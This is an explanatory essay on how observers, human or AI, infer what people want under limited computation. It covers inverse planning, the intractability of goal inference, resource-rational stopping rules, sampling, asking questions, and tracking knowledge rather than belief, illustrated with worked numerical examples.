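# Shortcuts that resource-bounded agents take when inferring human values

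## What it takes to infer what someone wants

Inferring what someone wants means reasoning backwards from their behaviour to the aims behind it. People do this to one another all day. AI systems do it too, because a system built to help someone has to learn what would help from that person's choices, requests and corrections. In each case an observer, human or AI, draws the inference from the behaviour of the person observed. The observer never sees the want itself, and many different wants could lie behind the same act. No observer has the time or computing power to weigh them all, so observers take shortcuts. Some shortcuts barely reduce accuracy, but others lead to misreadings, which are errors about what someone wants that recur in the same direction in the same kind of situation.

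The word "want" can refer to a goal, a preference or a value, which are easy to confuse. A goal is an outcome that someone seeks in one task, such as getting a loaf of bread on a trip to the bakery. A preference ranks options, as when a woman picks the bakery over the supermarket whenever both are open. A value is a lasting standard that shapes many preferences. If she thinks local businesses deserve support, that may also decide where she banks and who repairs her bicycle.

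### Planning in reverse

Much of the research rests on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, the idea that people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe. Even infants seem to expect this. When they are between six and twelve months old, they expect a shape moving on a screen to take the efficient route to its goal, and to find a new one when the obstacles change.

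Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned the principle into a calculation in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. A planner starts from a goal and works out what to do. In inverse planning, an observer infers the goal from the actions by considering how sensible they would have been for someone with each candidate goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning version. It uses behaviour to estimate a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it.

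Bayes' rule combines the pieces:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person has done anything. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The posterior on the left is their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidate goals add to one.

Suppose the woman stands at a street corner. The bakery is two blocks north and the library two blocks east, and the observer knows she is going to one of them. She has a book under her arm, so the observer starts with a probability of 0.7 for the library and 0.3 for the bakery. Then she walks north.

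To get the likelihoods, the observer needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

Here a is an action the person can take. Q(a) is the value, to someone with the goal under consideration, of taking that action and then acting as well as possible afterwards. The exponential function, exp, gives every action a positive probability. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost never errs. Some authors use costs instead of values, which puts a minus sign in front of β.

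Let Q be minus the total number of blocks she will walk, and let β be 1. If she wants the bakery, going north means walking two blocks, while starting east means walking four, since she has to come back. The probability that she goes north is then exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), or about 0.88. If she wants the library, the numbers swap, and the probability that she goes north is about 0.12. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264 for the bakery and 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 for the library. After rescaling, the probability that she wants the bakery is about 0.76, so one block of walking north has outweighed the evidence from the book. If she continues north for a second block when she could have turned back, the probability rises to about 0.96.

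How strongly a step counts as evidence depends on β, which is how reliable the observer takes the woman to be. The first block would have raised the bakery's probability to only 0.54 with β at 0.5, but to above 0.99 with β at 3. The formula also treats all her mistakes as random noise, so it can give wrong answers for people who err in the same direction every time.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall in the middle and three possible destinations. The animation paused at chosen moments, and participants rated how likely each destination was. Their ratings closely matched the calculation, even when the evidence was something the dot had not done. For example, when the wall had a gap but the dot went around the wall anyway, participants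 gave a lower rating to the destination it could have reached sooner through the gap.

The best-fitting version of the model allowed the dot's goal to change along the way. Baker and colleagues also tested a rule that needs much less computation. It uses only the dot's last move and takes the goal to be whatever that move was towards. For many paths, in mazes and in everyday life, this rule gives much the same answer as full inverse planning, so the experimenters had to include some more complicated trajectories to tell the two apart. This is early evidence for shortcuts, because an observer who sees mostly straightforward behaviour loses little accuracy by skipping the full calculation.

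None of this shows how people infer values. The participants inferred which letter a dot was heading for, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up greatly simplifies real life. They sketch a broader model in which people have general preferences that apply across situations and form new goals in each one, but the models they tested cover only the goals. Most experiments in this field likewise measure a goal, or at best a preference, in a small task with a short list of possible answers. Inferring values also requires an assumption about which lasting standard connects a person's choices in different situations. The woman at the bakery may want to support small shops, or she may just like the bread or live nearby. A hundred visits will not distinguish between these explanations unless something changes, for example if the bread gets worse and she keeps coming.

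### Where the computation goes

To fill in Q, the observer has to plan on the woman's behalf, which means imagining having her goal, searching for good routes and working out where each first step would lead. This is trivial in the street-corner example, with only two destinations and two streets. But planning generally takes a lot of computation, and the observer has to repeat it for every candidate goal.

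Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, keep the cost down by assuming that the person observed does not plan very far either. Their simulated person gets a planning budget, a cap on the amount of search before each action. Call the budget B. Following one candidate goal through T time steps takes at most B × T search steps, and doing the same for G candidate goals takes

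G × B × T.

Participants guessed which English word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. Each round had between 145 and 807 possible words, and a budget of 100 search steps per goal at each time step was among the settings that best matched human guesses. With 800 goals and 10 time steps, that budget takes 800 × 100 × 10 = 800,000 search steps. The two destinations at the street corner would take 2,000 with the same budget and number of time steps.

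Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the steps required, but G can grow quickly. Nine to eleven blocks were enough to spell hundreds of words. If a person might hold or lack each of 20 separate aims, there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and the 800,000 steps become about a billion at the same budget. Ten more aims multiply that by about a thousand.

B is unusual in the product because it describes the person observed but uses the observer's resources. It is easy to confuse the person's limits with the observer's, but they cause different mistakes.

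People's limited planning can mislead an observer about what they want. In a task used in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues, 2023), players run a simulated farm for 20 steps, adjusting inputs such as fertilizer and pesticide to bring several quantities close to target levels. They can see how the inputs and quantities affect one another, but in earlier work a model of planning only one step ahead best described the largest share of players. Simulated players who planned this way scored 0.069 when they went straight for the final target and 0.696 when they first aimed for a well-chosen intermediate target, although the final target was the same. An observer who assumed that the unaided players had full foresight could easily conclude that they did not care much about the target or wanted something else. More computing power would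 not correct that conclusion, because the observer's model is misspecified, meaning that it differs from how people really choose.

Limits in the observer have a different effect. An observer in a hurry might consider only three words and guess wrong because the right one is not among them, even though the person stacking the blocks made no mistakes. In this case, more computation does help, as does a better choice of which three words to consider.

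### When no fast method exists

Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, found that the three inverse-planning models from the maze experiments all run fast. This is partly because they allow only one goal at a time, but people often have several. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then watches him pass over a sour apple and happily eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet.

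Once the model allows several goals at once, the inference becomes NP-hard, which means that in the worst cases the time needed by any known exact method grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a problem of goal inference. In 3SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, and must determine whether any setting of the variables meets them all. Blokpoel turns each variable into a goal that the person may or may not have, and each condition into an action that occurs only if the condition holds. For example, one action might occur only if the person has the first goal, lacks the second, or lacks the third. A quick method for finding goals that explain all the actions would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and computer scientists generally believe that no quick method for 3SAT exists.

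Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare two ways the time needed can grow with input size. On their assumptions, an input of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds if the time grows with the square of the input size, but about 130,000 days if it doubles with each added unit.

The useful question is which restrictions bring the cost back down. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013) took it up in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, looking at five quantities: how many actions the observer sees, how many options the person has at each action, how many goals the person pursues at once, how many versions each goal can take (the son's hunger might be big, medium or little), and how much doubt remains about the likeliest explanation. Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise the results:

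| Quantities held small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Actions seen, options per action, simultaneous goals | No |
| Actions seen, options per action, versions of each goal | No |
| Simultaneous goals, versions of each goal | Yes |
| Versions of each goal, doubt about the likeliest explanation | Yes |

The third row is intuitive, because two goals with three versions each give only nine combinations, and an observer can check them all. In the last row, one explanation is so much better than the rest that a search can drop the rivals early. The two negative rows are more surprising. Watching a shorter stretch of behaviour does not make the inference tractable, and in the 2010 proof a single action is enough to encode the entire puzzle.

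Both positive results require that each goal come in only a few versions. Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known cultural process that guarantees this, although imitation, teaching and shared norms plausibly make behaviour less ambiguous and narrow the range of things people do. Something has to pick out the relevant possibilities before the inference starts, and that is a notoriously hard problem in its own right.

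People may still be able to do inverse planning despite these theorems, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and everyday life may consist mostly of easy ones. Blokpoel suggests that people may read each other quickly only when the person observed has few goals or when one reading stands out, and that experimenters could test this by making goals more ambiguous and timing the answers. If computer scientists are right that no fast algorithm solves 3SAT, the theorems do rule out an exact method that is fast in every case. Settling for a roughly right answer doesn't solve the problem in general, because approximating the most probable explanation is also intractable in general. Anyone who proposes a shortcut for reading people therefore has to say in which situations it works.

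### What makes a shortcut the right one

A shortcut that sometimes fails can still be the best thing to do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make this precise. Their idea goes back to AI research, where a program counts as bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. For a single judgement, they score each strategy h that a given mind is able to carry out:

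score(h) = E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

E is the average over possible outcomes, given the strategy, the situation, the surroundings and the mind. The first term is the expected utility u of the judgement that the strategy produces. The second, which is subtracted, is the expected value of the resources used. It depends on how long the strategy runs (t), how much mental capacity it occupies during that time (ρ) and what that capacity would have been worth elsewhere (λ). The resource-rational strategy is the one with the highest score. The value of computation is the same difference calculated for a single further step of thought.

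An example with invented numbers shows how this works for the lettered blocks. A thorough observer considers all 800 words, uses 800,000 search steps and is right nine times in ten. A hasty observer considers only the ten most likely words, uses 10,000 steps and is right eight times in ten. Each observer loses one point per 200,000 steps. If a right answer is worth 10 points, the thorough observer averages 9 − 4 = 5 points and the hasty one 8 − 0.05 = 7.95, so the hasty method is better. If a right answer is worth 100 points, the thorough method is better, averaging 86 points to 79.95. The two methods score the same when a right answer is worth 39.5 points. Which method is rational therefore depends on the value of a right answer and the penalty for each search step.

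The average can also hide a pattern. If the ten-word shortlist always leaves out rare words, its errors repeatedly affect the people who spell them. This is a misreading in the full sense, but the formula accounts for it only to the extent that someone has included the harm in u.

Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of this optimisation, so people can usually make a decision with a simple rule that suits it instead of solving the optimisation in their heads. They offer the framework as a method for building models of the mind, not as a finished standard for judging people. A researcher specifies the problem, guesses which operations are available and what resources each one uses, derives the best strategy, compares it with what people do, and revises the model. But the formula can rank any set of strategies, including strategies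 for an AI system, if someone can list them and estimate the resources each one uses.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues object in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) that this only moves the difficulty. If finding the best way to think is itself an intractable problem, leaving it to evolution does not make it tractable. Lieder and Griffiths had already conceded part of this point, writing that nobody should expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, because the processes that tune them are also limited and work from limited experience of the world. This weakens any defense of a shortcut that rests on people using it. Its popularity is some evidence that it worked well where people acquired it, but much weaker evidence that it will work well elsewhere.

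## When to stop thinking about what someone wants

The thorough and hasty observers of the lettered blocks each picked a method in advance and stuck to it, but most observers decide as they go. A shop assistant who sees a customer hesitate between two shelves can guess what the customer wants, ask, or think for another moment and then choose among the same options again.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the theory of when to stop thinking to Ronald Howard, who worked out in 1966 how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. In 1968 James Matheson applied the idea to calculation, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it as a way to control a chess program's search. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that decide optimally how much to think before they act. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions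 Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), which dates from 1987, applied similar reasoning to medical decisions. Around the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald used it to control the search of a program that played Othello.

### What one more thought is worth

Let b stand for what the observer currently believes about the person's goal, and U(b) for the expected value of acting on those beliefs straight away, with whichever action looks best. One more step of thought, c, would turn b into new beliefs b′. The observer can't know b′ beforehand but can average over the possible results. The value of computation is then

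VOC(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

Acting at once brings no improvement and uses no more time or effort, so its value is zero. Under the resulting stopping rule, the agent takes the thinking step with the highest value if that value is above zero, and otherwise stops and acts.

A step is worth taking only if some result of it would change what the observer does. Suppose a passer-by notices that the woman with the book has an untied shoelace. He would tell her about it whether she was going to the bakery or the library, so E[U(b′)] equals U(b), and any effort he spends inferring her destination is wasted. If he is deciding whether to tell her that the library has closed early, her destination matters and a second look may be worthwhile.

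The observer has to make this calculation with its own model of the person, which may be wrong. An overconfident model leads to a bad guess and also removes the reason to check it. At the street corner, an observer who set β at 3 when it was really 0.5 would be more than 99% sure of the bakery after one block, when it should be only 54% sure. Further thought would seem to add less than a hundredth of the value of a right answer, so the observer would stop.

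### How few samples can be enough

Calculating the whole posterior often takes too much computation, so an observer might sample from it instead. Each sample is one imagined explanation of the behaviour, and a goal's chance of being drawn equals its posterior probability. After a few samples, the observer picks the goal that came up most often.

Suppose the posterior is 0.7 for one goal and 0.3 for the other. The observer doesn't know these numbers and sees only which goal each sample brings up. Let q be the probability that most of the samples favour the likelier goal. The guess is then right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). One sample gives q = 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.58. Three samples give q = 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784 and an accuracy of 0.614. If a right guess is worth one point, the results after paying for the samples are as follows:

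| Samples | Accuracy | Score at 0.012 per sample | Score at 0.02 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.554 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.575 | 0.535 |
| Unlimited | 0.700 | | |

The best number of samples is three at the lower penalty per sample and one at the higher. Even unlimited sampling can't do better than 0.7, because the behaviour leaves that much doubt.

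The accuracy formula comes from *One and Done?* (2014), in which Vul, Goodman and colleagues asked how many samples a person should draw if the only drawback of sampling is the time it takes. Someone who has 100 seconds, needs one second to act and earns a dollar for each right answer would make about $50 by guessing randomly between two options. If drawing a sample also takes a second, one sample per decision leaves time for only 50 decisions, so even perfect accuracy would earn no more than guessing.

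Vul and colleagues averaged over all degrees of doubt between two options. They found that when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a single sample is best as long as acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. They consider a ratio of about ten plausible for laboratory tasks, though they call this speculation. Extra samples help most when the likelier option has a probability of around 0.7, so the example in the table is one of the less favourable cases for deciding quickly. More samples are also worth taking when there are more options, and the best number reached 75 in tests with up to 32 options and very quick samples.

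People do seem to answer some questions this way. When people are asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to the best statistical prediction. But the individual answers are spread out much as real baking times are, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. This is indirect evidence about how people infer what others want, since the task didn't require them to do that.

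More samples are worthwhile when one inference serves many decisions. Suppose each sample carries a penalty of 0.02, but the observer will use the result ten times. The penalty per decision falls to 0.002, and the best number of samples rises from one to fifteen, which gives an accuracy of 0.68. This is a reason to think longer about someone's values, which bear on many choices, than about a goal she will reach in ten minutes. Drawing too few samples also does more harm when the result is reused, because an observer who relies on one sample can misread the person in the same way ten times. Drawing a fresh sample for each decision would make the errors vary.

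Small samples also tend to miss rare possibilities, including disastrous ones. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where a player who imagines only one or two outcomes may never imagine the fatal one. Similarly, when a guest pushes away a dish with nuts in it, the host might reasonably put the probability of dislike at 95% and of an allergy at 5%. Three samples would miss the allergy 86% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest drawing high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability warrants. The observer would then have to correct for the extra draws to avoid overestimating how likely those possibilities are.

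Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects to the assumption that every sample takes the same amount of computation. Drawing an unbiased, independent sample from a posterior often takes as much computation as working out the posterior exactly. With the lettered blocks, the first sample could take the same 800,000 search steps as the full calculation, and later samples almost none. An observer who had done that much work should pick the most probable word. Vul and colleagues accept that producing an exact sample is probably slow. Rougher samples take less computation, but they can be biased or resemble one another, in which case the accuracies in the table no longer apply. The case for taking one sample therefore depends on whether the observer can get a good enough sample with little computation.

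### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

The table skips even numbers because a second sample alone doesn't improve accuracy. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the observer has a tie. But the second and third samples together raise accuracy by 0.034, which exceeds their combined penalty of 0.024 (0.012 each). An observer who checks only whether the next sample's benefit exceeds its penalty will stop at one, although three would be better.

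The same thing happens with questions. Suppose a booking assistant has to reserve a seat on the east or west side of a train running north. The traveller may take the morning train, when the sun is in the east, or the afternoon train, when it is in the west, and she may prefer sun or shade. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant learns only which train she will take, or only whether she prefers sun or shade, the two sides remain equally likely to suit her. If it learns both, it knows which side to book.

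If the right seat is worth one point and each question subtracts 0.1, an assistant that asks nothing averages 0.5. Asking one question lowers the average to 0.4, because one answer alone doesn't help. Asking both raises it to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An assistant that looks only one step ahead asks neither question and picks a seat at random.

The one-step formula is wrong because it values a step as if the observer had to act immediately afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's fuller definition, which includes the benefit of continuing in the best way and subtracts a penalty for the whole sequence. Under this definition the first question is worth 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, compared with −0.1 under the one-step formula.

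Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it finds a computation worth doing, the optimal policy continues too. In their simulations with 25 options, the rule's performance levelled off even as the penalty for each computation shrank, because soon no single computation could change the choice. A "blinkered" policy, which can plan many computations ahead as long as they all concern one option, did much better. But it requires that each computation bear on only one option, which isn't true of the traveller's answers, since they bear on both seats.

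Hay and colleagues showed that the optimal number of steps is, on average, at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per step. For the booking assistant, this limit is (1 − 0.5) / 0.1, or an average of five questions. A particular case can run longer. In one of their examples, the evidence for and against an option can cancel out and return the decision-maker to where it began. If thinking was worthwhile at the start, the decision-maker should then continue, however many steps it has already taken. Such runs become exponentially rarer as they get longer.

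Finding the best sequence of steps is itself a planning problem, and the effort it takes should be counted too. Deciding how much effort to spend on that problem also takes effort, and so on without end. Horvitz concluded that designers have to set a limit by experience or rule of thumb. Observers need a stopping rule that takes little effort to apply and looks far enough ahead to catch cases like the traveller's.

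### Asking instead of thinking

The same rule applies to asking the person what she wants, because a question also has a penalty and an expected benefit. Unlike more thinking, an answer can add information that her behaviour doesn't contain. In the sampling example, with a penalty of 0.012 per sample, the best an observer can achieve by thinking is an accuracy of 0.578 after subtracting the penalties. A truthful answer from someone who knows what she wants would raise the accuracy to 1, so asking is better unless the question's penalty is more than about 0.42.

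In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) use "value of conversation" to mean the benefit of asking a series of questions where each can depend on earlier answers. Seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find any number from 1 to 100, because each can roughly halve the remaining possibilities. The first question raises the chance of a right guess only from 1% to 2%, so most of its value comes from the later questions it makes possible.

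Some answers are useful because they make later thinking easier. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret number in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret number, but it cuts the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. A standard calculation of the value of information ignores the work of opening the safe, so it would assign those digits no value.

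An AI assistant can also learn by suggesting a change and seeing whether the user accepts it. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model a user who may reject a change either because it isn't much of an improvement or because it is too hard to check. An assistant that treats every rejection as dislike will repeatedly conclude that people don't want large changes, when they may only lack the time to review them. Zhu and colleagues also showed that, in their model, the assistant learns most about how hard a user finds it to check changes by proposing one that the user will probably reject. Tiny changes are easy for everyone to check, and almost everyone rejects enormous ones, so the assistant learns little from proposing either.

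One experiment tested the benefit of planning ahead on simulated users who wanted one of two finished designs. The assistant could make two proposals, and could either offer a finished design straight away or start with an intermediate step towards one of them. The intermediate step was worth little, but the user's response to it showed which design they preferred. An assistant that looked one proposal ahead never offered the intermediate step and ended at the preferred design in 55% of 200 runs. An assistant that looked two proposals ahead, and worked out how each possible response would change its beliefs, always began with the intermediate step and ended at the preferred design in 81.5% of runs.

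Looking further ahead was not enough by itself. Another version that planned two proposals ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first response succeeded in only 55.5% of runs. The user also benefited less than the success rates suggest. The average value of the outcome rose only from 4.53 to 4.73, because the wrong design was worth 4 points and the right one 5. In a longer task, two-step planning brought no improvement when users could easily check large changes. Two-step planning also takes more computation. With 20 possible proposals and two possible responses, looking one proposal ahead means considering 40 outcomes for each type of user, and looking two ahead means 1,600.

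Questions can take up a lot of the person's time. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, studied how a robot that physically assists someone, such as a powered exoskeleton, could learn which settings its user prefers. The user tries a new setting and compares it with the previous one, which they assume takes two minutes. They simulated three ways of choosing the next setting and counted the comparisons needed before the robot predicted preferences with 10% error:

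| How the robot chooses the next setting | Comparisons | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| By how much the comparison itself should reveal about preferences | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| By how much the result should reduce the uncertainty about other settings | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Planning ahead saves a lot of time, but nearly 14 hours is still a lot to ask of someone. Most of that time goes on very weak preferences. When Park and Collins tested only pairs of outcomes with a moderate or large difference in value, about 50 comparisons were enough, which would take less than two hours. Whether the other 12 hours are worthwhile depends on how much the user would gain from the finer adjustments. Neither of the two 2026 methods includes that judgement. Zhu and colleagues fix the number of proposals in advance, and Park and Collins measure progress towards a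 chosen level of accuracy.

### Whose losses count

The value of computation depends on how harmful delay and mistakes are, and someone has to specify both. Horvitz illustrates this with a computer system in an intensive-care unit. The system estimates the probability that a patient with breathing trouble has a certain condition, which determines whether to start a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise with time, but the patient gets worse. A physician has specified beforehand how quickly an answer loses value. Multiplying the value of the answer by this discount gives a curve that rises, peaks and then falls, and the system should stop at the peak. If the patient's oxygen level suddenly drops, the discount becomes steeper and the peak comes sooner. A method that gives a better early estimate but improves less later may then be the better choice.

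The discount represents the physician's preferences, while the patient suffers the delay. AI assistants raise the same issue because one party may pay for the computation while another suffers from the mistakes. The best number of samples for an assistant to draw then depends on which losses are counted. Suppose a company loses 0.02 points for each sample its assistant draws and one point when the assistant misreads a user. If only the company's losses count, one sample is best. If the user also loses nine points from each misreading, the total loss per misreading is ten points, and fifteen samples are best. If the user also loses 0.1 points of time waiting for each sample, the total loss per sample is 0.12 points, and the best number falls to three.

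People appear to think more when they have more to gain. Vul and colleagues compared 25 experiments in which participants repeatedly chose between options with different chances of paying out. They estimated how many samples the participants' choices implied and found that this number had a correlation of 0.61 with the amount at stake. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. The stakes were also the participants' own rewards, so the result doesn't show whether people think harder when someone else would bear the consequences of a mistake.

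### Objections to resource-rational explanations

Critics object that it is too easy to explain an apparent error as resource-rational. In the sampling example, one sample is optimal if the penalty per sample is between about 0.017 and 0.08, and three are optimal if it is between about 0.011 and 0.017. A researcher who sees someone draw one, three or fifteen samples can therefore always find a penalty that makes the behaviour rational, but the fit is no evidence that the person faces that penalty. The researcher could also adjust assumptions about memory limits or how the mind represents probabilities until the behaviour looked optimal.

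In their reply to critics, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths defended their approach as a method. That is fair, but it means accepting that a good fit doesn't prove people rational. Stronger evidence comes from separately measuring the time and effort that thinking takes, or from predicting how behaviour will change before seeing it. The theory has had a modest success with prediction, since it gives the direction of the link between stakes and sampling without anyone having to choose how much weight to put on time and effort. The objection has less force against the theory as a guide to building AI observers, because engineers can measure how much computation a system uses, though they still have to decide how much a misreading matters.

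A different objection is that limited resources can explain why someone learns too little from evidence, but it is harder to see how they could move a belief in the opposite direction. Religious believers who read and accepted a fabricated report that the New Testament was a fraud became more convinced that Jesus was the son of God. Similarly, when people lift two boxes of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, although experience should lead them to expect the larger one to be heavier.

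Halpern and colleagues partly answer this question by showing that if taking in each piece of evidence takes effort, a rational agent will eventually ignore further evidence. Early evidence then counts for more than late evidence, and two agents can see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose two managers are trying to work out whether a new colleague wants more responsibility. One starts at 50% and the other at 45%, and each stops watching once they are at least 90% sure either way. The colleague's first two actions are each three times as likely if she wants more responsibility as if she doesn't, and the reverse is true of her next four. The first manager reaches 90% after two actions and stops. The second reaches only 88%, keeps watching, and ends up 92% sure that the colleague doesn't want more responsibility. After seeing all six actions, the first manager would have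 been 90% sure of the same thing.

This explains some polarisation as resource-rational, and it predicts a mistake by observers who stop early. If new employees usually volunteer for everything in their first week, managers like the first one will repeatedly overestimate how much responsibility those employees want. Still, every observation that either manager takes in moves her belief in the right direction. The believers who accepted the report took in the evidence and moved the other way, so the effort of attending to evidence can't explain their response. An observer who assumes that everyone's errors come from sensibly saving effort will misjudge people like them.

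## Tracking what a person knows instead of what the person believes

The woman at the street corner knew where the bakery was. If it had moved last week without her knowing, she might have walked to the old address, and an observer who didn't notice her mistake could have concluded that she wanted something else on that street. People's actions depend on their beliefs as well as their wants, so an observer who infers wants from actions also needs some idea of what the person believes.

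This adds to the computation. If the person might hold any of K sets of beliefs, the observer has to plan for every pairing of a goal with a set of beliefs, which multiplies the search steps by K. The observer can avoid this by assuming that the person's beliefs are correct. K is then one and, as *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* points out, the observer only has to infer the person's intentions.

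A milder shortcut is to track what the person knows. *Mindreading in Conversation* (Westra and Nagel, 2021) explains why this should be easier than tracking beliefs. Suppose the woman thinks the bakery is on Mill Street and the observer knows it is on Station Road. To attribute that belief to her, the observer has to hold both addresses in mind and keep them apart, which Westra and Nagel call decoupling. Verbs like "know" are factive, meaning that anyone who says she knows the address is committed to its being right. To attribute knowledge, the observer therefore needs only the real address and a record of whether she has it too. An observer who keeps only this record can mark her as knowing or not knowing where the bakery is, but cannot record the wrong address she has in mind.

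### The box task

Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026) worked out when tracking knowledge is the best use of a limited capacity in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*. Their task resembles a story that psychologists have long told to children. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The children are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Sally has to be mistaken about where the ball is, because otherwise a child could answer correctly by saying where it is, without thinking about Sally.

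In the simulated version, an item goes into one of N boxes at random. The person observed, called the actor, sees this with probability Pr(A). With probability Pr(D), someone then takes the item out without the actor seeing and puts it into a randomly chosen box, possibly the same one. The actor then picks a box, hoping to find the item. With three boxes, an actor who saw the item go in picks that box about 91% of the time. An actor who saw nothing picks at random. The observer sees everything and has to predict the actor's choice, Y.

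The observer can't carry everything it sees into the prediction. Three facts matter: whether the actor saw the item go in (A), whether an unseen move followed (D) and which box came first (B, which from here on stands for a box and not for the planning budget). The observer condenses them into a record, Z. If X stands for the three facts together and S for the item's final location, the best record is the one that solves

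maximise I(Y; Z | S) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

Here I(X; Z) is the average information the record carries about the three facts, and C is the observer's capacity. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. I(Y; Z | S) is how much the record improves the prediction for an observer who already knows where the item is.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that the observer tracks the item's location, S, anyway, perhaps because it wants the item for itself, so knowing S uses none of its capacity. In their main example there are three boxes, the actor sees the item go in 20% of the time, and unseen moves happen 5% of the time. The item then ends up in its first box in about 97% of rounds. An actor who saw the item go in believes it is in that first box, so an observer who recorded this belief would nearly always be duplicating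 the location it already had. Recording whether the actor knows the location is more useful, because the observer can't work that out from the location itself.

The equations give an average of 1.04 bits per round for recording the actor's belief whenever the actor has one, and 0.70 bits for recording only whether the actor knows the location. The smaller record still achieves about 94% of the improvement in prediction that the best possible record would.

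### Three observers in four situations

Quillien and Taylor-Davies compared observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1 bit. The observer with no capacity can't tell one situation from another, so it always makes the same prediction, an average over everything that happens in the task. The observer with 0.5 bits tracks knowledge, but unreliably, because doing so without error takes 0.70 bits. The observer with 1 bit can also record beliefs.

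The table gives the probability, calculated from the model's equations, that an observer assigns to the box that really holds the item. The column for tracking knowledge describes an observer who tracks it without error. The predictions of the observer with capacity 0.5 lie between that column and the no-capacity column. The last column also gives the correct answer, and the observer with capacity 1 comes close to it.

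| Situation | Share of rounds | No capacity | Tracks only knowledge | Tracks beliefs when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the actor saw the item go in, and it stayed there | 19% | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| False belief: the item moved to another box unseen | 0.7% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Ignorance: the actor never saw the item go in | 80% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Accidentally true belief: the item left its box unseen and came back | 0.3% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

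When the actor knows where the item is, all three observers expect the actor to go there, and those with more capacity are more confident. When the actor doesn't know, the observers with capacities of 0.5 and 1 correctly expect that the actor might go to any box.

The observers' predictions differ when the actor has a false belief. Only the observer with capacity 1 predicts that the actor will go to the box where the item used to be. The observer with capacity 0.5 spreads its prediction almost evenly over the three boxes, slightly favoring the item's actual location. It has registered that the actor no longer knows where the item is, but not where the actor thinks it is.

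In the last situation, the observer with capacity 0.5 does worse than the one with no capacity. It first records that the actor knows where the item is, then deletes that record when the item leaves the box without the actor seeing. When the item returns to the same box, the actor's belief is true again, but the observer can't restore the record because it never stored which box the actor had seen. It therefore thinks the actor could go anywhere. The observer with no capacity still has its fixed bias towards the item's box, which happens to be right here.

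More capacity can therefore make a particular prediction worse, even though the observer uses it optimally. The record is best on average, and this situation comes up about once in 300 rounds. The same observer handles cases of knowledge and ignorance well, and these make up 99% of rounds.

### When the saving disappears

The saving depends on the observer already knowing where the item is. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies ran a control simulation in which the observer also had to use its limited capacity to represent the item's location, knowledge tracking disappeared. The low-capacity observer made the same predictions as an ideal observer, but with less confidence. It expected an actor with a false belief to go to the old box, and it did equally well with false beliefs, accidentally true beliefs and knowledge. So beliefs are not inherently harder to handle in this task, but they become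 harder when an observer saves effort by reusing its own picture of the world.

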